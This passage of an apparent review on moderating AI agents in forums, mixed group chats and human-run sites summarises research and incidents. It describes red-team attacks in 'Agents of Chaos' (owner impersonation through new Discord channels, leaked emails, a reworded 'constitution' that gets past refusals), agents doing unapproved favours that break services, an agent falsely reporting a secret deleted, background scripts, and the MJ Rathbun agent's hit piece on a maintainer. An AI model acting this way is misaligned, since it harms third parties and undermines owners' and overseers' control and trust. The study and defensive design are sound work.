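Two of the studies conflict on whether agents respond to rewards. *MoltNet* reports that they respond strongly to upvotes. After their most upvoted post, 71% of 9,214 agents wrote less like their profile descriptions, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But agents in the same data drifted away from their profiles during their first week, and the researchers didn't check whether drift was larger after a popular post than after an ordinary one. The evidence on posting is also mixed. The agents with the most karma wrote about 60% of their posts after their biggest success, but less popular agents wrote only about 35% of theirs after it. Li and colleagues did compare their results with chance, so their negative finding is more convincing, at least for very active agents.

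| Study | What it treats as a norm or as influence | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | A reply with cautionary keywords | More common under posts with action words | Whether the reply opposes the post |
| *MoltNet* | A recurring type of post, and complaints about token spam | Norms in 130 of 189 communities; 305 complaints | Whether complaints had any effect |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Downvotes and arguments in replies | Almost none | Whether agents objected politely |
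| Li and colleagues | Change in content after votes or comments | None beyond chance | Whether agents obey rules that don't affect their topics |

All four results can be broadly true together. Agents sometimes caution each other and complain, rarely downvote anyone, and don't visibly change what they write about. A moderator would want evidence that agents can sanction each other effectively, and so far there is none. Zhang and colleagues found 99,952 mentions of governance on Moltbook in nine days and treated them as a sign of spontaneous institutions, but agents can mention governance without enforcing anything.

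#### Reputation and shunning

Members can also enforce norms by trusting some accounts and avoiding others, but they need to know each account's reputation to do this. Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one of those received valid recommendations, which differed from each other. Since 81% of ordinary posts in their data had comments, the agents may have ignored the requests for reasons other than not knowing what to recommend, such as the low standing of the accounts asking. The researchers also found that the most central accounts changed from day to day, so there was no stable group of respected members whose disapproval might matter.

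Agents on Chirper, the older network of AI characters, didn't shun toxic members much either. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), which used an automatic scorer to label toxic posts, found that toxic and non-toxic accounts mixed more than they do on human networks. It also found that most toxic posts came from moderately toxic accounts, so even if every agent had shunned the few worst accounts, most of the toxic posts would have remained. On Moltbook, the ten accounts discussed above wrote about a fifth of everything labelled harmful.

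### Conventions and committed minorities

Laboratory experiments show that groups of agents can settle on shared behaviour when they have a reason to. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), pairs of agents repeatedly chose a name for something and were rewarded when their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet whole populations came to use the same name without central direction.

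The populations also tended to favour certain names, even when agents tested alone showed no preference. This can arise from how a model reacts to failure. Suppose it picks names A and B equally often at first, but gives up on B slightly sooner after a mismatch. The difference does not show in its first choice, but it grows with every round. A moderator who tests agents one at a time could miss this bias, much as tests of single agents could miss the fault in the driving experiment described earlier.

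Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority, a group of agents that always use another name whatever happens, can overturn an established convention. A simplified calculation shows why the size of the minority matters. Suppose a share c of a large population is committed to a new name, and every other agent copies the majority of its last five partners. If a share x of the population currently uses the new name, the share in the next round is

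c + (1 − c) × (10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵)

The last bracket is the chance that at least three of five random partners use the new name. The new name stalls at about 23% of the population when committed agents make up 16%, but slowly takes over completely when they make up 17%. These percentages only illustrate the mechanism, because the real threshold depends on the model, its memory and how firmly the old convention is established. But if the threshold in a community of 1,000 agents were 17%, someone could reach it with 170 accounts, about as many as two average owners had between them in Wiz's February figures.

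Unlike this game, Moltbook doesn't reward agents for matching each other, which may be why Li and colleagues saw so little convergence there. If a platform added such rewards, for instance by promoting agents whose votes agree with the majority, it might get stronger norms. But it would have little control over which norms emerged, and a determined operator might be able to choose them.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that agents can't be trusted to preserve their own standards indefinitely. It claims that a society of agents can't evolve continuously, stay completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged all at once, even if every agent starts out well aligned. This is a reason to keep checking agents' behaviour against a standard from outside the group, since members who learn what is normal from each other may all drift the same way. The argument doesn't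 predict that language on Moltbook will get steadily worse, because real forums aren't isolated. Operators give new orders, developers release new models and platforms rewrite instructions.

Within single threads, hostility does seem to attract more hostility. In *MoltNet*, 13.7% of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. After a hostile first comment, the share was 25.9%, compared with 11.1% otherwise. Divisive topics could explain part of this, because they provoke hostility from everyone. Most hostile comments got no reply, and the replies to the rest were mostly neutral. Ignoring a hostile agent avoids a quarrel, but then nobody tells the agent it has broken a rule.

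### When agents help each other around the rules

Peer enforcement assumes that an agent will object when another agent asks for something the rules don't allow. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a situation where it could agree instead. Two agents running the same model worked on separate tasks in a shared code repository, and each could edit only its own files. When one needed a change to the other's file, the rules required it to ask a reviewer. The reviewer answered during two warm-up tasks and was then unavailable for the next ten.

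The study calls it a favour when a file's owner makes a change that another agent's task needs but that is outside the owner's own task and has no reviewer's approval. It counts as a favour whether or not anyone requested it. The owner has permission to edit the file, so the change breaks no access control. Nobody told the agents to help each other, and they earned points only for their own tasks.

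Across four models, agents did favours on 46.9% of tasks, ranging from about 29% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to about 70% for GPT-6 Luna. Owners explicitly refused on only 1.4% of tasks. When they didn't make the change, they usually did nothing or said they approved without making it. In just over half of the favours, the owner acted on a request that the other agent had addressed only to the reviewer. In a second test, built from real open-source projects, agents did favours on 69.8% of tasks.

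Some tasks were designed so that the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team. Overall, 43.7% of favours on these tasks broke the service, although a safe alternative always existed. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but ranged from 25% to 75% for the other three models, which often helped the agent asking at the expense of the absent team.

The researchers then changed the conditions, using only GPT-6 Luna and 20 runs per condition.

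| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Blocked agent completed its task |
|---|---|---|
| Shared channel, ordinary instructions | 86% | 86% |
| Rule: send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 61% |
| No shared channel | 20% | 20% |
| Rule: edit only what your own task needs | 0% | 0% |

Without the shared channel, agents could no longer see requests meant for the reviewer, and all the remaining favours followed a direct request. Agents obeyed the rule about where to send requests, but it worked less well because owners still read the requests in the channel and acted on them. Telling owners what they could edit stopped favours completely. A forum that tells agents not to ask each other for credentials, for example, should therefore also tell them not to hand any over.

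Each reduction had a drawback, because the blocked agent couldn't finish its task without help. The reviewer was also unavailable for every task that counted, a harsher condition than in most real workplaces. Keeping the reviewer running might prevent many favours without a new rule, but these experiments didn't measure that.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried telling agents about the damage. On trap tasks, a report that traced each failure to the change that caused it cut the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 20.7%. Agents did favours on more of the tasks (87%, up from 77.5%), but the share of tasks with a harmful favour still fell from about 34% to 18%. A cautionary reply on a forum could work in a similar way if it named the specific harm a post had caused, though no study has tried this.

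Helping also depended on having turns to spare. When the researchers cut the owner's allowance from 15 turns per task to 8, favours fell to 43% of tasks, and with 4 turns they disappeared. Favours returned to 87% of tasks when the researchers then told owners to help where possible. Policing a forum is also extra work, so agents with a tight token budget may skip it unless they are told to do it.

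### What peer enforcement can be used for

Moderators can use agents' objections as an alarm. A moderator who had counted complaints about token spam could have seen the problem spreading, even from communities the spam hadn't reached. Manik and Wang's keyword search is accurate enough for this because a person reads each flagged thread before acting, so a false alarm wastes only a minute. A reply can also warn later readers while a dangerous post waits for review. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the median time to the first comment was 55 seconds, but most comments had no argumentative connection to the post.

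A platform could prompt agents to object more often by adding a step to its check-in instructions, such as reporting any post that contains a password. Zerhoudi and colleagues believe that agents perform explicit steps and ignore general advice, but their evidence is mixed. Around 1 March, Moltbook told agents to upvote everything they enjoyed. In the few days of data after that, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly.

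The most striking result is an 88% fall in new agents' first-day activity after Moltbook limited them on 8 February, but other changes may also explain much of it. Nearly all of the fall was in comments, and comments collapsed across the site that same week as token posts flooded it. The platform would do better to give the reporting step to a random half of its agents and compare the two groups.

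Reports from agents shouldn't be enough on their own to remove a post or suspend an account. An operator with many accounts could use them to report a rival, and agents that share a model may all misread the same post. Counting all reports from one operator as one limits this abuse. Catching a shared misreading requires a human reader or a different model.

#### Signs that nobody is enforcing the rules

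The most direct way to test whether agents police each other is to plant harmless posts that plainly break a written rule, such as one showing a fake password, and count how many agents object or file a report within a day. If hardly any do, real leaks are probably going unnoticed too. Moderators can also compare the downvote rate on posts they have confirmed as harmful with the rate on a random sample. If the rates are similar, downvotes don't help identify harmful posts.

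If agents do object, a platform can test whether the objections change the offenders' behaviour. It can place the objections at the top of the next check-in for a random half of the accounts that received them, then compare how many in each half break the same rule again. Detecting a drop in the repeat-offence rate from 30% to 20% would take about 290 accounts in each half. A busy forum could collect that many within weeks, while a small one would need several months.

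If most warnings come from two or three accounts, or use nearly the same wording, they may reflect one operator's moderation script rather than a norm among the agents. The script may still be useful, but the warnings will stop when that operator switches it off.

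## Running group chats that mix people and agents

In a mixed group chat, such as a shared Discord server, people can object when an agent misbehaves, but the agents can also influence them directly. If there are several agents, they answer each other, sometimes while nobody is watching. Three agents may look like a majority when they agree only because they run on the same model. A newcomer may not know who controls which agent. An agent that handles its owner's email can also repeat something private to everybody in the chat.

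### Six agents and twenty researchers

For the paper *Agents of Chaos*, a team based largely at Northeastern University ran six OpenClaw agents in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a lasting memory, an email account and access to Discord. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instruction files. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Each agent had an operator, whom the team called its owner.

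The team described eleven case studies, most of them failures, and five other attempts that the agents mostly resisted. The cases most relevant to running a group chat are those in which an agent had to deal with someone other than its owner.

#### Orders from strangers

The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. Two agents, Doug and Mira, listed folders, created files and transferred data for a researcher who had no authority over them. Their owner paid for the tokens but didn't benefit from the work.

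The results were worse when a researcher put pressure on Ash. He complained about a lost email, accused Ash of breaching privacy and said time was running out, then asked for a list of recent emails in a precise format. Ash returned 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails.

Ash also gave way when a complaint was justified. It had published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them rejected every remedy it offered. Ash removed the names from its memory files, showed him what it had removed and finally agreed to leave the server, although it refused to delete its whole memory. More than an hour later, its owner told it that the server belonged to Ash, and it immediately agreed to stay. The team concluded that agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. An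 agent may therefore follow its owner's instructions only until someone else puts more pressure on it.

#### A borrowed name

Discord users can change their display names, but each account keeps a permanent user ID. When a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris, in a channel where he and Ash had already talked, Ash noticed that the ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicion and accepted him as Chris. It followed his orders to delete the files that held its memory and configuration, change its name and give him administrative access.

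Another researcher later used the same trick to spread a false accusation. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that a named person was planning to harm him and other Jews, and told it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several of them asked her about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account happened to be suspended.

#### Private data and false reports

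In a test with invented data, an agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails. When the stranger asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent the text with the number, bank details and medical information unredacted. A filter that only looks for suspicious requests would have allowed the second request.

A researcher entrusted a secret to an agent named Ash. Ash said it would reply only by email, then mentioned the secret's existence in a public Discord channel. The agents did not reliably keep track of who could read which channel.

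When the researcher asked Ash to delete the email containing the secret, Ash had no tool for doing so. It asked her twice for approval but never asked its owner, and then wiped its own email setup. Ash reported that the secret was gone, although the owner could still see the message in his mailbox on the email provider's website. In a group chat, a false report like this can mislead everyone who reads it, including other agents that then act as if the job is done.

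#### Conversations that don't end

The team's first apparent loop was a false alarm. Two agents kept answering each other until a worried owner shut one down, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

The researchers then deliberately created a loop by telling Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a new question. The exchange lasted about an hour, until the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. While it ran, they designed a coordination protocol and wrote a skill that nobody had requested. Flux also set up a background job to check for messages from Ash indefinitely. The February version of *Agents of Chaos*, which still circulates, reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The revised version corrects the length.

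Sharing a channel also confused Flux about its own identity. It mistook its earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code publicly so that the two could compare. Ash correctly explained the error but didn't intervene, and Flux took about six minutes to resolve the confusion.

#### Bad habits that spread

One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in memory. He could edit the document at any time, and he later added "holidays" with instructions for how Ash should behave. On one of them, Ash was supposed to talk other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time, but he reworded the instructions after each refusal, and it eventually complied in every case. He also added a list of banned members, and Ash enforced it by removing several researchers from the server.

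Ash then shared the link with another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to control that agent too. Agents can pass on useful knowledge in the same way. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked through the differences between their machines until Mira succeeded.

#### When the agents resisted

The same agents resisted other attacks. Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when a researcher called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis wouldn't edit stored emails directly, although it had the access. The attempt described earlier to plant a fake system broadcast also failed. The agent turned down more than 14 variations of a related trick that used false signs of authority.

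Doug and Mira once helped each other be more careful. A researcher asked both of them to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira did it. After reading Mira's account in their shared channel, Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira promised to refuse such requests in future, but the team did not find the new rule in Mira's memory files, so the promise may not have outlasted the conversation.

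In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents refused to believe him. They then asked the Discord account to confirm that it was still Andy's, but an impostor would have confirmed this too. Each agent also took the other's agreement as extra evidence, although both relied on the same check. The agents reached the right answer, but if the story had been true, the real Andy would have had no way to regain control.

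### Counterexamples without rates

The team's stated aim was to prove that weaknesses exist. One successful attack is enough for that, but it doesn't show how often the attack would work. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the team didn't record every failure, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

The refusals are equally weak evidence of safety. Even if the 14 refused variations were independent trials of one attack, a true success rate of 19% would still produce 14 refusals about 5% of the time (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05).

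*Agents of Chaos* also can't show that the presence of other people and agents caused the failures, because it has no comparison group. Jarvis might have disclosed the same email to a stranger in a private chat. To measure the effect of other participants, researchers would need to send identical requests to copies of one agent, some in a one-to-one chat and some in a busy channel. The study doesn't support ranking the two models either, since they ran on different servers, had different owners, and faced different attacks.

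The setup was unusually permissive. The team acknowledges that it didn't follow OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. The results are still relevant to ordinary operators, because few seem to restrict their agents' commands either.

### How several agents influence one person

No one measured how the agents in those cases affected people's opinions. Song, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) by having about 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents took each participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. All groups read the same arguments in the same order, so only the number of agents presenting them differed.

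| | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards agents that disagreed, on a six-point scale | −0.16 | 0.51 | Not significantly different from one agent |
| Increase in how extreme opinions were when agents agreed | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Participants who described feeling pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |

Three opposing agents shifted people's opinions about 0.67 points further than one did, or roughly 0.7 standard deviations. Five agents did not shift them further than one did, perhaps because people resist when the pressure becomes too obvious. The finding on opinion is fragile because the number of agents affected opinions on video games but not on self-driving cars, and neither significant result would remain significant after a strict correction for the four comparisons the researchers made.

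The evidence that larger groups create more pressure is stronger. In all four questionnaire comparisons, people reported feeling more need to agree with five agents than with one. However, the five-agent group was almost seven years younger on average than the others, and younger people tended to report more pressure from five agents, so age may explain some of the difference. Participants did not find the arguments more convincing when more agents made them. One said it felt like being left out by a school clique, and others noticed when the host agent announced that everyone else agreed.

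#### Agreement and dissent

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 participants chat with three agents. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant. In another, one opposed and two supported them, and in the third, supporters switched sides one after the other. On questions of fact, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest. The change was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than in the switching group, depending on the point in the conversation. People facing three opponents also became confident sooner than people facing one.

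When agents switched positions gradually, the effect came later. By the end, participants who saw this were about 0.77 standard deviations more confident than those with a single opponent, as if they were treating each switch as new evidence. Others became suspicious when an agent changed its mind without a reason. Effects were smaller and less consistent on questions of value.

The study has no one-agent group, so it doesn't replicate the earlier comparison. It also can't fully separate the effect of agents agreeing with each other from the effect of their arguments, since three opponents will usually give a person more opposing points to read than one would.

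More AI advisers can also help people. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 participants, who made predictions about income, reoffending and dating with advice from AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. They relied too heavily on panels that agreed strongly, while a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused them. The advisers were simple statistical models with written explanations, and they didn't talk to each other.

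That separation matters because a majority is informative only if its members make different mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or about 78%. Five would reach 84%. But three agents that always give the same answer are still right only 70% of the time, however convincing their agreement looks. Agents that share a model, or read each other's replies before answering, may be close to this second case.

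People can also be influenced by conversations they only watch. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. But the research it summarizes on conformity to robots is mixed. One study found no significant effect, and another found that children conformed while adults tended to resist.

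#### When agents become a large share of the group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whole groups instead of one person at a time. In each of 40 rounds, members were paired randomly and anonymously, and described the same abstract shape. After each round, they saw their partner's description and how closely it matched their own. The researchers measured agreement by how similar in meaning the final descriptions were on average.

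| Share of agents | Final similarity | Who moved further towards the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | Not applicable |
| 12.5% | About 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
| 33.3% | 0.534 | People |
| 50% | About 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 0.725 | People |

Having a few agents in a group seemed to help it agree on the terms people used, but a large majority of agents led it to adopt the agents' terms instead. People preferred descriptions such as "a sitting rabbit", while groups dominated by agents described triangles and squares. Even when agents made up only one third of the group, they contributed 60.7% of the words in the final shared vocabulary.

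The exact percentages are a poor guide to the share of agents at which a real group chat will tip. The reported sample sizes suggest that each condition had only one group of 24, with just six people in the group that was 75% agents. One unusual group could therefore change the whole pattern, whatever the statistical tests on its members show. The model also mattered, since agreement in the 33.3% condition rose from 0.534 to 0.725 with a smaller one.

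A moderator can watch for people in a channel starting to adopt the agents' vocabulary and no longer offering their own. If this happens, the moderator can remove half the agents for a week to see whether the discussion becomes more varied.

### Rules for a mixed room

#### Give authority to accounts, not names

An agent should recognise its owner by the account's permanent user ID in every channel, including new private ones. Adding the ID to the agent's instructions would probably have helped Ash, but the model could still ignore it under pressure. It's safer for the software around the model to check the ID before allowing a sensitive action, such as deleting files or reading email. Other members can still ask the agent questions, but only the owner's account can authorise those actions.

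This doesn't help if someone steals the owner's account. The owner and moderators should agree in advance on a second way to confirm identity outside Discord, which would also let the real owner recover control. As on a server with a moderating bot, only people should remove members.

#### Keep private data out of reach

Shared channels need a rule against posting private data, but Ash's public reply about a secret suggests that agents will sometimes break it by accident. The owner can prevent more leaks by using a separate agent for the room that has no access to personal email or files. That agent will be less useful, since it can't check a calendar or find an old message.

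If an agent must have such access, software can scan each message for account numbers and passwords before posting it. The scan might have caught the Social Security number, but not a personal secret written in ordinary words. Moderators can test the rule by planting made-up details in an agent's mailbox and asking for them indirectly, as the researchers did with Jarvis.

#### Cap consecutive agent turns

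Suppose two agents each answer the other after 30 seconds. The channel then receives a message every 30 seconds, which in one day adds up to

86,400 / 30 = 2,880 messages

A cap of six consecutive agent turns ends the exchange after 6 × 30 = 180 seconds, or three minutes.

The saving in tokens can be far greater than the saving in messages, because an agent may reread the conversation each time it answers. If messages average 100 tokens and the agents reread everything, they read 1,500 tokens of earlier messages over six turns, and about 415 million over a full day of 2,880 messages (100 × 2,880 × 2,879 / 2). Real agents shorten or drop old messages, so the actual total would be much lower, but long exchanges still use more tokens per message than short ones.

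The cap should count all agent messages since a person last wrote. If each agent had its own allowance of six, three agents could write 18 messages between them. Messages from scheduled jobs must count too, because those jobs kept Ash and Flux talking. The server has to enforce the cap, because an agent may not be able to stop itself. During the dispute over the published names, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who addressed it.

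A turn cap does little if someone writes a short message every three minutes, because each message resets the count and the agents can continue at almost the full rate of 2,880 messages a day. This resembles the accidental exchange that worried the owner in *Agents of Chaos*. Adding a limit of 30 agent messages an hour would hold the total to 720 a day, no matter who keeps prompting them.

Both limits can interrupt useful work. In the published excerpt of Doug and Mira's conversation about downloading papers, Mira reported success in the sixth message, so a slightly harder problem would have hit the cap. Moderators can let an owner extend the limit for one task in a separate thread. If runs of agent messages in the main channel often stop at exactly six and resume after a one-word reply, somebody is probably replying just to reset the count.

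#### Label agents and show which ones belong together

Each agent's label should show that it is an agent, who owns it and which model it runs on. Lee and Lee also suggest showing whether agents share tools, memory or sources, so that people can tell independent support from repetition. If an owner objects to revealing the model because attackers can use that information, the label can show that several agents share a model without naming it.

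Labeling agents as AI won't remove the pressure to agree. Song and colleagues told participants that they would be talking to AI agents, and some still felt left out. When a group needs advice from several agents, it helps to collect all the answers before the agents can read each other's. The room's software also shouldn't announce that all the agents agree. Moderators can count one vote per owner, as a forum can with upvotes.

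Agents also need labels they can read. Flux mistook its own messages for another agent's even though they carried its user ID, so the software should clearly mark each agent's earlier messages as its own.

#### Give moderators a stop command

A stop command should block an agent from posting even if the agent doesn't cooperate. Asking the model to be quiet isn't enough, as Ash's repeated announcements showed. Moderators should be able to stop one agent or all of them, and the server should check the sender's user ID so that an impostor can't use the command.

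Blocking an agent's messages doesn't stop its work on the owner's machine. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background scripts with no end point, which could have kept running after Ash left Discord. The owner also needs a command that stops scheduled jobs and scripts. Moderators can test both commands during a quiet hour. They can time how long the last message takes to appear and ask the owner to check the machine itself for anything still running, since the agent's report may be wrong.

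#### Test in a separate room

People will want to try impersonation and other tricks on the room's agents. Testers need a separate server for this, with copies of the agents that have no real contacts, private data or accounts on other sites. A separate Discord channel isn't enough, because the agents in it can still act outside Discord. The false accusation in *Agents of Chaos* was part of a test, but the agent Ash had a working email account and sent the accusation to real people.

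A test room also lets moderators measure how often attacks succeed, which the red-team study couldn't provide. They can repeat the same request in fresh sessions, record every attempt, and run the set again whenever an owner changes an agent's model or instructions. To be 95% confident that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, they would need 59 independent attempts without a success.

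## Handling agents that enter sites built for people

Members of an encyclopedia, code repository or discussion site expect a person behind every account and give their time on that basis, whereas people in a mixed group chat usually know that agents are present. A volunteer who spends an hour reviewing a beginner's code hopes the beginner will learn and stay. An agent takes the same hour, may retain nothing from it, and can submit forty more changes overnight.

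A site can ban agents, label them, approve them one by one, or confine them to certain areas. Bans are the simplest. According to Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), those running the chat network reaffirmed that it should ban agent software able to "wander", because agents had already caused trouble for their own administrators. But a site can't inspect the software at the other end of a connection, so a ban mostly catches agents that admit what they are or behave oddly. Labels let useful agents stay, but depend on operators being honest. Approval lets a site check agents before they do any damage, but takes up volunteers' time. Confinement needs less checking, but keeps agents away from most of the useful work.

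Some projects reject agents but accept people who use AI. A participant in BIPs' *Add AI policy* (2026), a discussion about the repository for Bitcoin improvement proposals, wrote that the project doesn't, for now, want autonomous agents to open or drive changes. The draft policy still allowed AI assistance if the work met the normal standard. The distinction makes sense because a person who used a model can answer questions about the result, but a reviewer sees only the code and may not be able to tell who submitted it. Norman (2026), in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, found that most AI-written changes submitted to the OpenStreetMap website passed its automated tests. Norman also expects that the least careful users won't read an AI policy.

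### Four sets of written rules

Wikipedia, GitHub and Discord had rules for automated accounts before language-model agents arrived. For Reddit, the table uses the policies on AI content collected in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). The policy versions differ in age, so a moderator should check for later changes before relying on them.

| Site and version | What counts as a bot | Who must disclose | Who enforces |
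|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, bot policy of May 2024 | Software that edits without further human decisions; very fast assisted editing may also count | The operator, through a labelled account that names them | A volunteer group approves tasks; any administrator can block |
| GitHub, terms of November 2020 | A "machine account" used only for automated tasks | A person must register the account and accept the terms, but needn't label it publicly | GitHub, and maintainers within their own projects |
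| Discord, long-standing platform rules | An account created for an application; automating an ordinary account is forbidden | Discord labels application accounts itself | Discord, and the administrators who admit applications to a server |
| Reddit, AI policies of April to June 2025 | No published definition of AI-generated content | Advertisers, for political ads with AI-generated content | Reddit, and volunteer moderators who can add stricter rules |

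GitHub's rule makes a person responsible for a machine account without telling other users who that person is. Discord's label is more visible, but it doesn't mark an agent that secretly uses a person's account. Wikipedia asks for the most information and requires the most volunteer work.

Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to get approval for each task, usually after a short supervised trial. The account's name must make clear that it is automated, and the operator must repair any damage. Without special permission, a bot shouldn't make more than 20 edits a minute. Operators can run harmless automation without approval if they confine it to their own user pages.

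Two of the policy's other provisions suit agents well. Unsupervised bots generally aren't allowed to make changes that depend on context, such as spelling corrections, and writing an article requires far more judgement. Operators also shouldn't use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot, which gives other editors a person to talk to. An agent that answers complaints about itself can turn one bad edit into a long dispute.

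#### What earlier bots did to each other

Wikipedia's earlier bots followed fixed rules, yet they still undid each other's edits. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues counted these reverts over the encyclopedia's first ten years. On English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a person reverted other people about 3 times.

These numbers overstate the conflict. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker re-examined the reverts later in 2017 and found that most were routine maintenance, such as one bot updating a link after a page had moved. A site that counts agents' reverts should read a sample of them before deciding that the agents are fighting. The history of bots is also an imperfect guide to agents, because an approved bot has a known task, while an agent may choose a new one at every check-in.

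### An agent that complained about its block

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist created several Wikipedia articles and edited others, mostly about AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles flagged its writing on 6 March. The account then replied that it was an agent running on OpenClaw and Claude, and added a notice to its user page, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

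Wikipedia editors blocked the agent for running unapproved bot scripts, according to Gizmodo. They didn't need a new rule about AI agents to block it. In a blog post on 12 March, the agent accepted that the block followed Wikipedia's policies.

The discussion continued because blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk pages. When an editor asked about the agent's purpose, its long answer included the alleged name of its operator. Wikipedia forbids revealing other users' identities, and nobody could tell whether the name was right. The agent also posted a complaint accusing editors of incivility and harassment, and they then removed its access to the talk page. Moderators who need to identify an operator should ask for a person to contact them privately, since an agent may publish its operator's name or invent one.

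Editors had also tried posting a string of characters that makes Claude models stop responding. It stopped the agent the first time but failed days later, and an editor found evidence that the operator had changed the code in between. The string can also interfere with other people's tools. Readers of a maintainer's blog suggested that copies of it, scattered around another agent's code repository, had stopped Claude from researching that agent's behaviour. An account block is more reliable and doesn't have this side effect.

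Finding the agent was the harder problem, because TomWikiAssist edited at a human pace and a limit of 20 edits a minute would not have exposed it. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses. Unlike TomWikiAssist, it didn't explain itself. Both were caught, so The Wikipedian's account can't show how many less conspicuous agents went unnoticed.

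On 20 March, English Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline on AI text. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) notes that the previous wording covered only articles written from scratch. Editors may still use AI for translation and to refine their own writing. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains that they must review those refinements and that the model can't add content of its own. The guideline applies whether a person or an agent submits the text, so editors can remove an article without determining who wrote it. They still need the bot policy for an agent that makes small edits, adds links or argues on talk pages.

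### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers had received so much poor AI-written code that they began requiring each change to have a person who could show they understood it. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, by maintainer Scott Shambaugh, describes what happened when he applied that rule in February 2026.

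An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) noted that the task was labelled "Good first issue", which projects generally use for work suited to newcomers. Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It had searched for personal information about him and mixed what it found with invented details.

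GitHub records show that the agent was active for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening, 10 February, until Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in and an apology before the end. It then kept submitting code to other projects.

The operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack and called the agent a social experiment. By the operator's account, the agent ran on a separate virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported maintainers' comments, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. Its personality file encouraged strong opinions and included instructions not to back down, but also not to be unpleasant.

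Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The long run of activity and the speed of the research are good evidence of automation, but they don't rule out a short message from the operator during those 59 hours. Nobody outside has seen the private logs, and the operator had a reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh argues that the exact origin matters little to the person attacked, because harassment is easy and hard to trace either way.

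The rule kept the code out, but it left one volunteer exposed as the person who had enforced it. A project can reduce that risk by sending refusals from a shared account with a standard explanation, although this makes it harder for honest newcomers to ask a particular reviewer for help. It can also prepare a short public record of each disputed decision. This would have helped here because errors soon spread beyond the agent's blog. 404 Media reported that Ars Technica withdrew an article about the case that contained quotes fabricated by AI.

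Under GitHub's terms, somebody was responsible for the agent's account, but the maintainers couldn't reach that person, and the agent stayed active for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as evidence. A site can stop an agent from posting and still preserve the evidence by suspending the account's write access and keeping its earlier activity visible, with a warning on any post that attacks a named person.

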